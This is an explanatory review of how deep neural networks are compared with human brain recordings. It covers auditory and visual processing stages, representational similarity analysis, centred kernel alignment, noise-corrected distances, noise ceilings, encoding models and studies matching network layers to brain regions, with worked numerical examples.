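# Representational similarity between deep neural networks and human brain activity: what the comparisons show and where they fall short

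## What is compared when a network is set beside a brain?

Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems respond in matching ways to the same inputs. To compare a deep neural network with a human brain, researchers record a volunteer's brain activity while the volunteer listens to a story or looks at pictures. They then run the same material through the network and calculate how closely its internal activity matches the recording. A deep neural network is a computer program built from layers of many simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the program does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or transcribing speech. This training usually uses no brain data, but the network's internal activity can still predict neural responses, according to earlier work cited in *Bidirectional representational alignment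 between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026).

In this field, "representation" means only the pattern of activity that a stimulus evokes in a network layer or a brain region. Measuring that pattern does not show whether the rest of the network or brain uses it.

Much of the early work concerned vision. Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, point out that object recognition studies use still images, whereas speech is a sequence, and the response to any moment of it depends on what came before as well as on the sound itself. Comparing responses to speech therefore means taking time into account in both the network and the brain.

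### The sentence in the listener

Suppose a person hears someone say "The bark echoed across the yard." The cochlea, in the inner ear, separates the sound into frequencies. The auditory nerve carries the result to the brainstem and midbrain, and it then passes through the thalamus to the cortex. The processing up to this point is largely acoustic. *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex* describes the outcome as a faithful time-frequency representation of the sound, including the cues a listener needs to tell vowels apart and follow the rhythm of syllables.

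The auditory stream runs from the primary auditory cortex through the superior temporal gyrus (STG) to language regions in the frontal lobe. The primary auditory cortex lies in Heschl's gyrus, a ridge on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, deep inside the fold that separates that lobe from the frontal and parietal lobes. In *Functional characterization of human Heschl's gyrus in response to natural speech*, Khalighinejad, Patel and colleagues (2021) recorded from inside this ridge in eight neurosurgical patients. From the ridge's rear inner end to its front outer end, tuning to particular frequencies weakened and the representation of phonemes strengthened. Phonemes are the speech sounds that distinguish words, like the /b/ that separates "bark" from "park". Researchers think acoustic information turns into phonetic information in the STG, which is on the outer side of the temporal lobe.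 Further along the stream is the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG), a language region low in the frontal lobe.

Speech takes two routes through the brain in Hickok and Poeppel's dual-stream model, which *A narrative review of the anatomy and function of the white matter* describes as the most widely accepted account. A ventral (lower) stream in both hemispheres maps sound to meaning, and a dorsal (upper) stream, mostly in the left hemisphere, maps sound to the movements of speaking. A listener who hears "bark" uses the ventral stream to recognise the word and the dorsal stream to repeat it. The division is not strict, because people may silently articulate while they listen. *Evidence for a Spoken Word Lexicon in the Auditory Ventral Stream* compares the ventral stream to its counterpart in vision, where simple features are also processed early and whole objects, like whole words, are processed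 towards the end.

This suggests a sequence of processing stages that one might hope to match with the layers of a network, but the evidence for a strict sequence is weaker than the textbook diagram implies. In *Parallel and distributed encoding of speech across human auditory cortex*, Hamilton, Oganian and colleagues (2021) recorded from 636 electrode sites in nine patients and found a patch at the back of the STG that responded as early as primary auditory cortex did. They acknowledge that timing alone cannot prove that the patch has its own input, so they also stimulated the tissue electrically. Stimulating primary auditory cortex made patients hear sounds that were not there but left their perception of speech intact. Stimulating the STG disrupted speech perception without making patients hear such sounds.

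Hullett, Leonard and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel encoding of speech in human frontal and temporal lobes*, found frontal sites in 17 patients that responded to speech as early as the earliest sites in the superior temporal gyrus, often within 80 milliseconds. In regressions, the sound's frequency content predicted these early frontal responses better than word meanings did, which would be unexpected if the frontal lobe received only fully processed linguistic information. Baek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic acoustic-to-categorical representations of phonemes and prosody*, reached a similar conclusion using representational similarity analysis of magnetic recordings of brain activity. Their 29 participants heard German words that varied gradually from "Bar" to "Paar", and brain responses to the exact sound and to the perceived category arose largely in parallel.

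Hamilton and colleagues still found some order in their recordings. Responses to speech grew stronger from the inner to the outer parts of auditory cortex, while responses to pure tones weakened. The auditory stream is therefore a safer guide to how regions are arranged than to when they respond, and this limitation applies to any study that assigns network layers to places along it.

### The sentence in the network

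A network that works on sound receives the sentence either as the raw waveform or as a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy at each moment and frequency. A text-based language model receives no sound. Software splits the written sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers, so the model's input is the same whether the speaker shouted or mumbled.

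From there on the arithmetic is much the same. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the result, which is the unit's activation. The activations of all the units in a layer at one moment, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, so a layer of 500 units gives a list of 500 numbers. Over a half-hour story, these vectors make up a table with a row for each time step and a column for each unit. This table is compared with a table of brain activity, whose columns are electrodes or small volumes of tissue.

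Studies that compare networks with brains often use text-based language models and self-supervised speech models. Text-based language models learn only from written words. A common example is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained to predict the next token. Self-supervised speech models learn from audio without transcripts. HuBERT learns by predicting masked stretches of speech, and wav2vec 2.0 learns by picking out the true content of a masked stretch from a set of distractors. Li and colleagues trained versions of both on 960 hours of English speech. Each version has seven convolutional layers, which summarise short, fixed windows of sound, followed by twelve transformer layers, which combine information from across the utterance.

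Speech recognisers learn to turn audio into text. Some, such as OpenAI's Whisper, are transformers, while others are recurrent neural network transducers. *Parallel hierarchical encoding of linguistic representations in the human auditory cortex* (Keshishian, Mischler and colleagues, 2025) uses a transducer with two branches. One branch has six layers that process the spectrogram, and the other has a single layer that processes the letters the network has already produced. A small joint network combines the two to choose the next letter. The layers are recurrent, so each keeps an internal state and updates it as new input comes in. *Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition* (Brodbeck, Hannagan and Magnuson, 2025) treats this frame-by-frame accumulation as a possible account of how people recognise speech.

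These kinds of model overlap. Engineers often train a self-supervised model further on transcripts, and Li and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0 before and after that step. *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia* summarises literature in which both GPT-2 and the self-supervised speech models strongly predict cortical responses, despite receiving different inputs, text for GPT-2 and sound for the speech models.

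### Input that has not yet arrived

A sentence that begins "The bark" could continue with "peeled" or "echoed", and only that next word settles whether the speaker means a tree's bark or a dog's. In a causal model, the network's state at any moment depends only on input up to that moment (the term doesn't refer to cause and effect). Its activations at "bark" are therefore the same in both sentences, apart from small differences due to pronunciation. Earlier sentences may bias these activations towards one sense, as they may bias a listener, and the state at the next word can reflect the correction. In a bidirectional model, the state also depends on later input, so the activations at "bark" can already differ according to whether "peeled" or "echoed" follows.

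A causal network uses only the input up to the current moment, while a bidirectional one also uses later input, which a listener would not yet have heard. Nima Mesgarani, senior author of the transducer study, says in *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages* (Fadelli, 2026) that a causal network is appealing because it processes speech as it happens, much as the brain does. All the layers of that transducer are causal, as are those of GPT-2. HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper's audio encoder are usually bidirectional.

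The context a network receives also depends on how researchers present the input. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a common procedure for text, in which the vector for each word is computed from that word and up to 20 words before it. For speech, researchers often slide a window of 16 to 64 seconds along the recording and keep only the activations for the last frame in it. Because the window ends at that frame, even a bidirectional model receives no later audio.

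Look-ahead can also enter through the model that predicts brain responses from the network's activations. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) used a second, smaller bidirectional network to make these predictions from Whisper's activations. When a causal network was substituted as a check, the time course of the predictions kept its overall shape. "Bidirectional" is also used in an unrelated sense for studies that predict brain activity from the network and then the network's activations from the brain.

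### Why nobody can pair a unit with a piece of brain

The brain's side of the comparison comes from one of a few recording methods:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks slow changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain, in small blocks of tissue that researchers call voxels.
- Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) pick up the brain's electric or magnetic fields from outside the head, with precise timing and coarse location.
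- Intracranial EEG (iEEG) uses electrodes that surgeons have placed on or in the brain for medical reasons, often to locate the source of epileptic seizures; electrocorticography (ECoG), with electrodes on the brain's surface, is one form of it.

None of these yields anything that corresponds to a unit in a network. A voxel pools the activity of many neurons, and so does an electrode, which doctors place according to the patient's medical needs. Keshishian and colleagues had 526 sites in the relevant regions across fifteen patients, of which 291 responded to speech, and no two patients had the same coverage. The network's units also come in an arbitrary order. If the same design is trained again from different starting values, there is no reason to expect unit 212 to do what unit 212 did before. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*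 (2026) gives this lack of correspondence as the reason for comparing systems indirectly.

One family of methods compares geometry, meaning the distances between a system's activity patterns for different stimuli. For example, the pattern for the word "bark" should be close to the pattern for "park" and far from that for "growl" if activity follows sound, but closer to "growl" if it follows meaning. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher tabulates these distances separately for the brain and the network, then checks whether the two tables agree. This does not require matching parts of the network to parts of the brain.

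The other family of methods fits a regression, called an encoding model. For each voxel or electrode, researchers find the weighted combination of a layer's units that best reproduces the recorded response, then test it on held-out data. Li and colleagues used this approach, as did Keshishian and colleagues, who condensed each layer to 256 numbers per time step, fitted a separate regression for every combination of layer and electrode, and assigned each electrode to the layer that predicted it best. Predicting brain responses from the network is more common than RSA. It is also more permissive, since the regression can give heavy weight to a few useful features of a layer and ignore the rest, whereas RSA in its basic form uses the layer's features without reweighting them. Both methods produce an alignment score, but scores from the two families do not measure quite the same thing.

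### Who wants the comparison

Neuroscientists want a working model of the brain, but each of their older theories supplies only part of one. Li and colleagues observe that cognitive models of word recognition, such as Cohort and TRACE, account for much of the psychology of listening but do not explain neural coding and perform poorly on natural speech. Earlier encoding models, built on features that researchers chose by hand, explain neural responses but do not provide a unified account of how people perceive a sentence. A trained network takes in real speech and performs a useful task with it, and researchers can inspect every number inside it. Mesgarani speaks of treating such a model as a "transparent" version of the brain.

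Nobody fully understands the network or the brain it is compared with. Keshishian and colleagues object that good predictions alone replace one black box with another, so they also tested which features of speech, from pitch and phonemes to word meaning, each network unit and each brain site encoded. The survey by Oota and colleagues distinguishes the goal of predicting brain activity accurately enough to simulate experiments from the goal of learning which features drive that activity. A study can achieve the first while making little progress on the second.

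Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal states stand for, ask whether networks arrive at concepts that people would recognise. A network's counterpart of "dog" or "promise" should be easier to find if the network sorts the world roughly as people do. Some of these researchers hope that the answer also bears on AI alignment in the other sense, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) cautions that matching representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for matching behaviour, because two systems can produce the same outputs from different representations, or different outputs from similar ones. It argues more modestly that representations constrain what a system will learn to do, and that a mismatch in them may help researchers find out why its behaviour departs from ours.

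## How does representational similarity analysis work?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between responses, so it doesn't require matching a network's units to parts of the brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). The tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens it to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which could be similar even though São Paulo is far larger.

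### Two tables of distances

The researcher presents the same n stimuli to a volunteer and a network, and records a vector of each one's response to each stimulus. The brain vectors and network vectors can differ in length because the researcher measures distances only within each set. If the stimuli are spoken words, which last several hundred milliseconds, the researcher must also decide whether to average the responses over each word, pick one moment, or repeat the analysis at successive moments.

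The next step is to calculate a distance for every pair of stimuli, separately in each system. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four sounds give six distances and 100 sounds give 4,950. The classic measure is the correlation distance. For two response vectors a and b, it is

d(a, b) = 1 − r(a, b)

where r is the Pearson correlation across the voxels, electrodes or units:

r(a, b) = Σₖ (aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √[ Σₖ (aₖ − ā)² × Σₖ (bₖ − b̄)² ]

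Here aₖ is the response of voxel, electrode or unit k to the first stimulus, and ā is the average of those responses. The distance is 0 for patterns of the same shape, about 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for exactly opposite ones.

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) arranges these distances in a square grid, with one row and one column per stimulus. The diagonal is zero because each stimulus is identical to itself, and the values below the diagonal mirror those above it. For n stimuli, the n(n − 1)/2 values above the diagonal therefore contain all the information in the matrix.

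Suppose the stimuli are the spoken words "bark", "park", "growl" and "howl". The distances below are invented, and the pairs are ranked from closest (1) to most distant (6).

| Pair | Network distance | Brain distance | Network rank | Brain rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bark, park | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| bark, growl | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| bark, howl | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
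| park, growl | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| park, howl | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| growl, howl | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last step is to correlate the two lists of distances. Researchers often use the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the ranks. When no two distances in a list are equal, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ gᵢ² / [m(m² − 1)]

where m is the number of pairs and gᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pair i. The squared differences in the table add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. In both systems the rhyming words lie close together and the words that sound different lie far apart.

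The same procedure can link more than two kinds of data. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* describes RDMs for 24 objects from fMRI, EEG at particular moments and the layers of a vision network. Each RDM holds 276 distances in the same order, so the researchers could correlate the RDMs across all three sources.

### Choosing the distance and the correlation

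The correlation distance can mislead because it ignores how strong a response is overall. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes two stimuli that barely affect a brain region. The recorded patterns are then mostly noise, so their correlation is near 0 and their distance is near 1. In the RDM, the stimuli look clearly different, although nobody could tell from the recording which one the volunteer had received.

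Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, avoids this problem because weak patterns lie close together. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for noise. Its squared form is (a − b)ᵀS⁻¹(a − b), where a and b are the two patterns and S is the noise covariance, a table of how much each channel fluctuates and which channels fluctuate together. A difference between two patterns counts for less if it lies in a direction in which the recording is noisy. This suits fMRI, where noise often affects many voxels at once.

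The choice of correlation can also change which model appears to fit best. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlation because a recording may distort neural distances in a non-linear way, so a model can reasonably predict only their order. However, Spearman's rank correlation can favour models that predict many equal distances. A model that only separates animals from objects, for example, gives the same distance to every pair of animals. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two simplified models of this kind scored significantly higher on Spearman correlation than the model that had generated the data. The true model scored highest on Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation that handles ties differently.

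A correlation of 0.83 is high, but the six distances come from only four sounds, so they provide less evidence than six independent measurements would. Each sound contributes to three distances, so one odd response to "howl" would change half of them. If the distances were independent, their ranks would agree this well by chance about 3 per cent of the time. A better test shuffles the names of the sounds in one RDM, so that whole rows and columns move together. Four names have 24 possible orders. Two of these give a correlation of at least 0.83: the true order, and the order that swaps "bark" and "park" in the brain's RDM, which gives 0.94. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or about 8 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The toolbox of Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 stimuli for this test.

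### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers who compare one network with another often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from similarities instead of distances. In its linear form, they first subtract from each unit's responses that unit's average over all the stimuli. The similarity Kᵢⱼ between stimuli i and j is then the dot product of their patterns, meaning that one multiplies each unit's two responses and adds up the products. If K holds the similarities in one system and L those in the other,

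CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

CKA gives a value between 0 and 1. It draws on the same information as RSA, because the squared Euclidean distance between two stimuli is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, and a full set of squared distances determines the centred similarities. The two methods weight that information differently. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that linear CKA is equivalent to comparing RDMs with a cosine similarity that corrects for the dependence between distances sharing a stimulus. The equivalence assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong across measurements.

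The invented distances for the four words give a Spearman correlation of 0.83, a Pearson correlation of 0.90 and, if each pattern is first standardised, a CKA of 0.96. An alignment score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

### Correcting distances for noise

Noise in a recording makes patterns look further apart than they are. Suppose two sounds evoke the same activity in 100 voxels, and each measurement of each voxel carries independent noise with a variance of 1. The measured difference in each voxel is the difference between two noise values, which has a variance of 2. Over 100 voxels, the expected squared distance is therefore 200, although the true distance is zero.

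If the noise is the same for every stimulus, it adds the same amount to every squared distance and leaves their order unchanged. Uneven noise can change the order. van den Bosch and colleagues simulated four pairs of stimuli, with correlated noise within one pair. Part of the noise cancelled out in that pair's difference, so its distance came out too small relative to the others and the order changed. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that an RDM can therefore reflect the structure of the experiment instead of the representations.

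Cross-validated distances remove the bias by using repeated measurements. The researcher computes the difference between two patterns separately in two runs of the experiment, multiplies the two differences voxel by voxel, and adds up the products. A real difference has the same sign in both runs, so its products are positive. Noise is independent between runs, so its products are as often negative as positive and average to zero.

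If two sounds evoke identical activity in two voxels, the true distance between them is 0. Noise might still produce a measured difference of (1, −1) in the first run and (1, 1) in the second. The ordinary squared distance is then 2 in each run. The cross-validated distance multiplies the two runs' differences voxel by voxel and adds the products, which gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0.

The most common version combines this with the Mahalanobis distance and goes by the name "crossnobis". For N runs it is

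d = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σₛ≠ₜ δₛᵀ S⁻¹ δₜ

where δₛ is the difference between the two patterns in run s, and the sum covers all pairs of different runs. Some estimates will fall below zero when the true distance is small. Researchers should keep these negative values in the analysis, since replacing them with zeros would bring the upward bias back.

All this requires presenting each stimulus more than once. Without repeats, and with uneven noise, van den Bosch and colleagues see no way to recover even the order of the distances, and they advise changing the experiment. This is a problem for research on natural speech, where a volunteer may hear a long story only once.

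### The noise ceiling

Cross-validation makes distance estimates accurate on average, but each estimate is still noisy. Two people's RDMs will differ because of this noise and because of real differences between the people, so even a perfect model of the group could not correlate perfectly with each person's RDM. The noise ceiling is an estimate of how strongly such a model would correlate with them.

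Nili and colleagues calculate the noise ceiling as a range. For the upper bound, they convert every participant's distances to ranks, average them over the whole group, and correlate each participant's RDM with that average. The result is slightly too high, because the average includes the participant's own noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's RDM with the average of everybody else's. This result is slightly too low, because an average of noisy data from a limited number of people only approximates the true RDM. The true model's score should lie between the two bounds.

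A correlation of 0.3 would be a poor result under a noise ceiling of 0.9 and a good one under a ceiling of 0.35. If the best model falls short of the ceiling, the brain data contain consistent structure that it does not explain. Reaching the ceiling does not prove a model right. If the ceiling is low, the experiment is too noisy to reveal the model's remaining faults, and researchers need better data before they can improve the model.

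### Generalising to new people and new stimuli

Researchers usually want to know which of two models is better in general, so they have to account for chance in their choice of both participants and stimuli. Many analyses account only for the choice of participants, by computing both models' scores for each participant and running a t-test on the differences.

Schütt and colleagues simulated experiments comparing two models that were equally good over a pool of 1,000 stimuli. Each experiment used a smaller set drawn from that pool. A valid test at the 5 per cent level should declare a difference in no more than 5 per cent of such experiments. Tests that accounted only for variation among participants did so in up to 60 per cent, and the error rate rose as the number of participants grew to 40. One model will fit any small set of stimuli slightly better by chance. More participants make the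 estimate of this advantage more precise until it becomes statistically significant, even though the advantage would vanish with different stimuli.

Researchers use a bootstrap to estimate how much the scores would vary if the experiment were repeated with new participants and stimuli. They repeatedly draw participants and stimuli at random from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculate the scores each time. The spread of these scores is the estimate. If a stimulus is drawn twice, the distance between its two copies has to be left out, because it is always zero and every model predicts it correctly.

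Drawing people and stimuli together overstates the uncertainty, however. If P is the variance due to the choice of people, C the variance due to the choice of stimuli and E the variance due to measurement noise, the correct total is P + C + E. The simple double bootstrap yields roughly P + C + 3E, because noise enters once with the people, once with the stimuli and once on its own. Drawing only people gives P + E, and drawing only stimuli gives C + E. Schütt and colleagues therefore double the sum of those two and subtract the result of the double bootstrap:

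2(P + E + C + E) − (P + C + 3E) = P + C + E

In their simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli. They note that researchers using encoding models, which have the same problem, usually estimate uncertainty from the test data alone or not at all.

### Predicting the response directly

An encoding model keeps the individual voxels and electrodes that RSA sets aside. Let X be the table of a layer's activations, with one column per unit, and let y be the response of one voxel. The model predicts y as Xw, where w is a list of weights, one per unit. A layer can have thousands of units and the recording may be short, so many different sets of weights would fit the data equally well, including some that merely fit the noise. Ridge regression, a common way to deal with this, penalises large weights. It chooses the w that minimises

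‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Researchers choose the penalty λ by trying several values on data set aside for the purpose. They then apply the weights to new stimuli and correlate the predicted responses with the recorded ones. This correlation is the alignment score, and every voxel or electrode has its own.

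An encoding model can rescale each unit's responses through its weights, but basic RSA cannot. Suppose a layer has two units, which respond to sounds A, B and C with the values (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). The squared Euclidean distances are 1 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. If the first unit's responses are all ten times larger, the patterns become (10, 1), (20, 1) and (10, 3), and the distances become 100, 4 and 104. The representational dissimilarity matrix has changed, and the sound closest to A is now C instead of B.

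Multiplying one unit's activations by 10 has almost no effect on a regression. If the best prediction for a voxel was 3 times the first unit plus 2 times the second, enlarging the first unit changes its weight to 0.3 and leaves the predicted responses identical. With a ridge penalty, the results differ slightly because smaller weights are penalized less, so the regression relies more on the enlarged unit. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling all units to the same variance beforehand.

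Whether this freedom is useful depends on the question. An encoding model can map which voxels respond to which features, while an RDM cannot because it summarises the whole region. But Schütt and colleagues point out that when a network and a recording both have many dimensions, the result depends heavily on the assumptions that constrain the weights, so the score reflects both the network and those assumptions. A flexible regression can also give high scores to networks that work quite differently from the brain. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) treat the two approaches as complementary.

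### Adjusting the proportions

Basic RSA may be too strict, because two systems could contain the same features in different proportions. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, give the example of two vision networks that both detect edges at every angle. One has equal numbers of units for each angle, while in the other, most units detect the same angle. Their RDMs would differ greatly even though both networks contain the same features. Recording methods can also distort the proportions, since a voxel averages over many neurons and exaggerates whatever they have in common.

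Reweighted RSA allows for such differences without fitting every voxel separately. Squared Euclidean distances add up across features, so the researcher can calculate an RDM for each feature and combine them:

D = v₁D₁ + v₂D₂ + … + vₚDₚ, with every v at least 0

In the example with sounds A, B and C, a weight of 1/100 on the first unit's RDM restores the original distances. Weights cannot be negative, because a feature that separates two stimuli cannot bring them closer together, whatever its strength. An encoding model with 100 features needs 100 weights for every voxel, whereas reweighted RSA needs 100 for the entire region. Like any fitted model, reweighted RSA must still be tested on new data.

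Storrs and colleagues used this method to test nine image-recognition networks, published between 2012 and 2018 and long since superseded. The oldest, AlexNet, had 8 layers and the deepest, DenseNet-201, had 201. All had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The brain data came from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places in an fMRI scanner. For each of the 1,891 pairs of pictures, the researchers calculated the crossnobis distance between the two activity patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway that responds to whole objects.

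To limit the number of weights, they reduced each layer to 100 principal components, the directions in which its responses varied most over a separate set of 3,020 photographs. They weighted the components within each layer to match the brain, then weighted the layers and combined them into one RDM for the whole network. In every round they held back 12 pictures and five people, fitted the weights to the rest, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the predicted distances and the distances measured in the five people.

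Without reweighting, every layer of every trained network fell significantly below the noise ceiling. Untrained copies of the networks, with random connection strengths, explained on average about 12 per cent of the variance not due to noise when each network was taken as a whole. Either training the networks or reweighting their components raised this to roughly 20 per cent, and doing both raised it to 48 per cent. Training on object recognition had apparently given the networks useful features, but in proportions unlike those in the brain.

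Reweighting also made the networks hard to tell apart. The trained and reweighted networks differed from one another no more than the participants did, and the scores of three were statistically indistinguishable from the lower bound of the noise ceiling. Neither depth nor object recognition accuracy predicted which network matched the brain better. MobileNet had the lowest score of the nine when untrained and unweighted, and the highest once trained and reweighted. Storrs and colleagues conclude that what the networks share matters more than how they differ. They add that a better model could still exist, since the result shows only that there was no clear discrepancy with this set of pictures and brain data.

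The choice of method also affected which layers best matched each part of the brain. The researchers repeated the analysis for the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes what the eyes see. Early layers would be expected to match this region best, and later layers to match the inferior temporal cortex. Without reweighting, the trained networks matched both regions best at almost the same depth, 59 per cent of the way through the network for the primary visual cortex and 56 per cent for the inferior temporal cortex. After reweighting, the figures were 48 and 70 per cent, which is the expected order.

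## Do network layers line up with stages of the brain?

A network's layers have a fixed order, and textbooks also order the brain's sensory regions. To see whether the two orders agree, researchers use RSA or an encoding model to compute an alignment score for every layer-region pair. They then check whether the highest-scoring layer for each region gets deeper from the first sensory regions to the later ones. The test compares a network's layers only with one another, so a network can pass even if all its layers fit the brain poorly.

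### The claim in vision

The idea took hold in vision research. Early fMRI studies compared the brain with convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. Lower layers best matched the first visual areas, and higher layers best matched later ones. In one of these studies, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used RSA and found that a network reached the noise ceiling. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks*, pointed out that this ceiling was very low, with a lower bound of about 0.15 to 0.2.

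One study compared 14 image-recognition networks with data from three fMRI experiments, each with six or ten participants. The participants saw blocks of pictures from categories such as cats, chairs, faces and houses, and the study averaged the brain's response over each block to reduce noise. It then used RSA to find the layer that best matched each of six visual regions in each participant. With ordinary photographs, the best-matching layer got deeper from earlier to later visual regions in 10 of the 14 networks in the first experiment, 13 in the second and 8 in the third. Seven networks showed this order for every set of images, including filtered photographs and artificial shapes.

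Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam also measured the share of explainable variance that each layer captured, by dividing each correlation between network and brain by the lower bound of the noise ceiling and squaring the result. Several networks captured essentially all of it in the early visual areas, but the best result in the two later regions, which process whole objects, was about 60 per cent. Brain and networks both separated living things from inanimate objects, but the brain responded very differently to faces and bodies, while the networks' higher layers represented them similarly. With artificial shapes, no network fully captured even the first two visual areas, although the layers of eight networks still followed the expected order.

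In the more recent *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner trained hundreds of networks to sort photographs into between 2 and 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000. They derived the classes from another network's responses to the photographs. They split the photographs in half along the direction in which those responses varied most, then split them again along the next directions, so that three splits gave eight classes. On RSA, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the later visual areas of humans and macaques at least as well as networks trained on 1,000. They also matched people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out better than any other model tested. Broad classes alone were not enough, since networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels scored below an untrained network.

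Training made little difference to how well networks matched early visual areas, and the network that best matched the macaques' primary visual cortex was untrained. The match between early layers and early visual areas may therefore come more from the convolutional design than from learning. For late layers and higher visual areas, dividing images into a few broad categories may be enough to produce a match. Both matches could arise without the network and the brain going through the same steps in between.

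### Two steps in auditory cortex

In the best-known early study of hearing, Kell and colleagues trained a network to recognise words and musical genres. Its middle layers best predicted fMRI responses in primary auditory cortex, and its deeper layers best predicted those in surrounding regions. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, asked whether this was true of audio networks in general. They tested nine networks that engineers had built for tasks such as transcribing speech, captioning sounds and separating speakers, and ten of their own, trained to recognise words, speakers, background sounds, musical genres or several of these at once.

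The brain data came from 28 people who had listened to 165 two-second natural sounds in an fMRI scanner. Because fMRI is slow, the researchers reduced each voxel's response to one number per sound and averaged each network unit's activation over the two seconds. They used both encoding models and RSA, and compared every network with a hand-designed model of auditory cortex, a bank of filters tuned to how quickly sound fluctuates over time and across frequencies.

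All ten of Tuckute and colleagues' own networks predicted the fMRI responses better than the filter bank did, but only five of the nine engineering networks did. The exact reason the other four did not is unclear, because the engineering networks differed in design, task and training data. Three speech recognisers, including a version of wav2vec 2.0, did worse than all of the researchers' main networks, so the ability to transcribe speech is evidently a poor guide to how well a network will predict brain responses. One likely reason for the recognisers' low scores is that engineers had trained them on clean recordings. When Tuckute and colleagues retrained their own word and speaker networks without background noise, the scores fell on both RSA and regression.

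In nearly all of the 15 networks that beat the filter bank, the layer that best matched primary auditory cortex came earlier than the layer that best matched the surrounding regions. This ordering appeared in two separate groups of volunteers and with both methods. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the architecture but destroys what the network has learned. Architecture alone therefore did not produce the ordering.

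However, the correspondence had only two reliable steps. An early layer best matched primary auditory cortex, and a later one best matched the regions around it. The layers that best matched the surrounding regions to the front, side and back did not clearly differ. The best-matching layer also depended partly on the method. The best layers according to RSA accounted for only 21 per cent of the variance in the best layers according to regression. Noise in the recordings cannot explain this disagreement, because each method gave much the same layers in both groups of volunteers.

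### Layers and regions that match nothing

Recordings with finer timing show gaps in the sequence. Wingfield, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks*, used an older kind of speech recogniser, in which a network labels each moment of sound with a phonetic unit and a separate statistical model assembles these units into words. The network's input layer contains only the sound's energy at different frequencies. Five layers of 1,000 units each follow, then a "bottleneck" of 26 units and an output layer with about 6,000 phonetic units.

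Sixteen volunteers heard 400 spoken words while the researchers recorded EEG and MEG together. The researchers then estimated where on the cortex the activity arose. For RSA, they compared each layer's responses to every pair of words in steps of 10 milliseconds, which produced a series of RDMs for each layer. They built similar series for small overlapping patches of auditory cortex and compared them with the layers' series at delays of up to 250 milliseconds, since sound takes time to reach the cortex and evoke a response.

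In the left hemisphere, the input layer matched a region towards the back of the superior temporal cortex at delays of up to 70 milliseconds. The later layers mostly matched a region further forward, at a delay of about 170 milliseconds. The matching area was large for the second and third layers and smaller for the fourth. The sixth layer and the bottleneck also matched, but the fifth layer and the output layer had no significant match.

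Wingfield and colleagues describe this as a quasi-hierarchical organisation. Five of the layers peaked in roughly the same place at roughly the same time, so the order is not strict. Depth may mean less in this network than in others because every layer receives information from the same 125 milliseconds of sound. A deeper layer can transform that sound further but cannot take in more of the word. The result for the fifth layer fell short of significance, but EEG and MEG locate activity only roughly, so this does not prove that the brain has no such representation.

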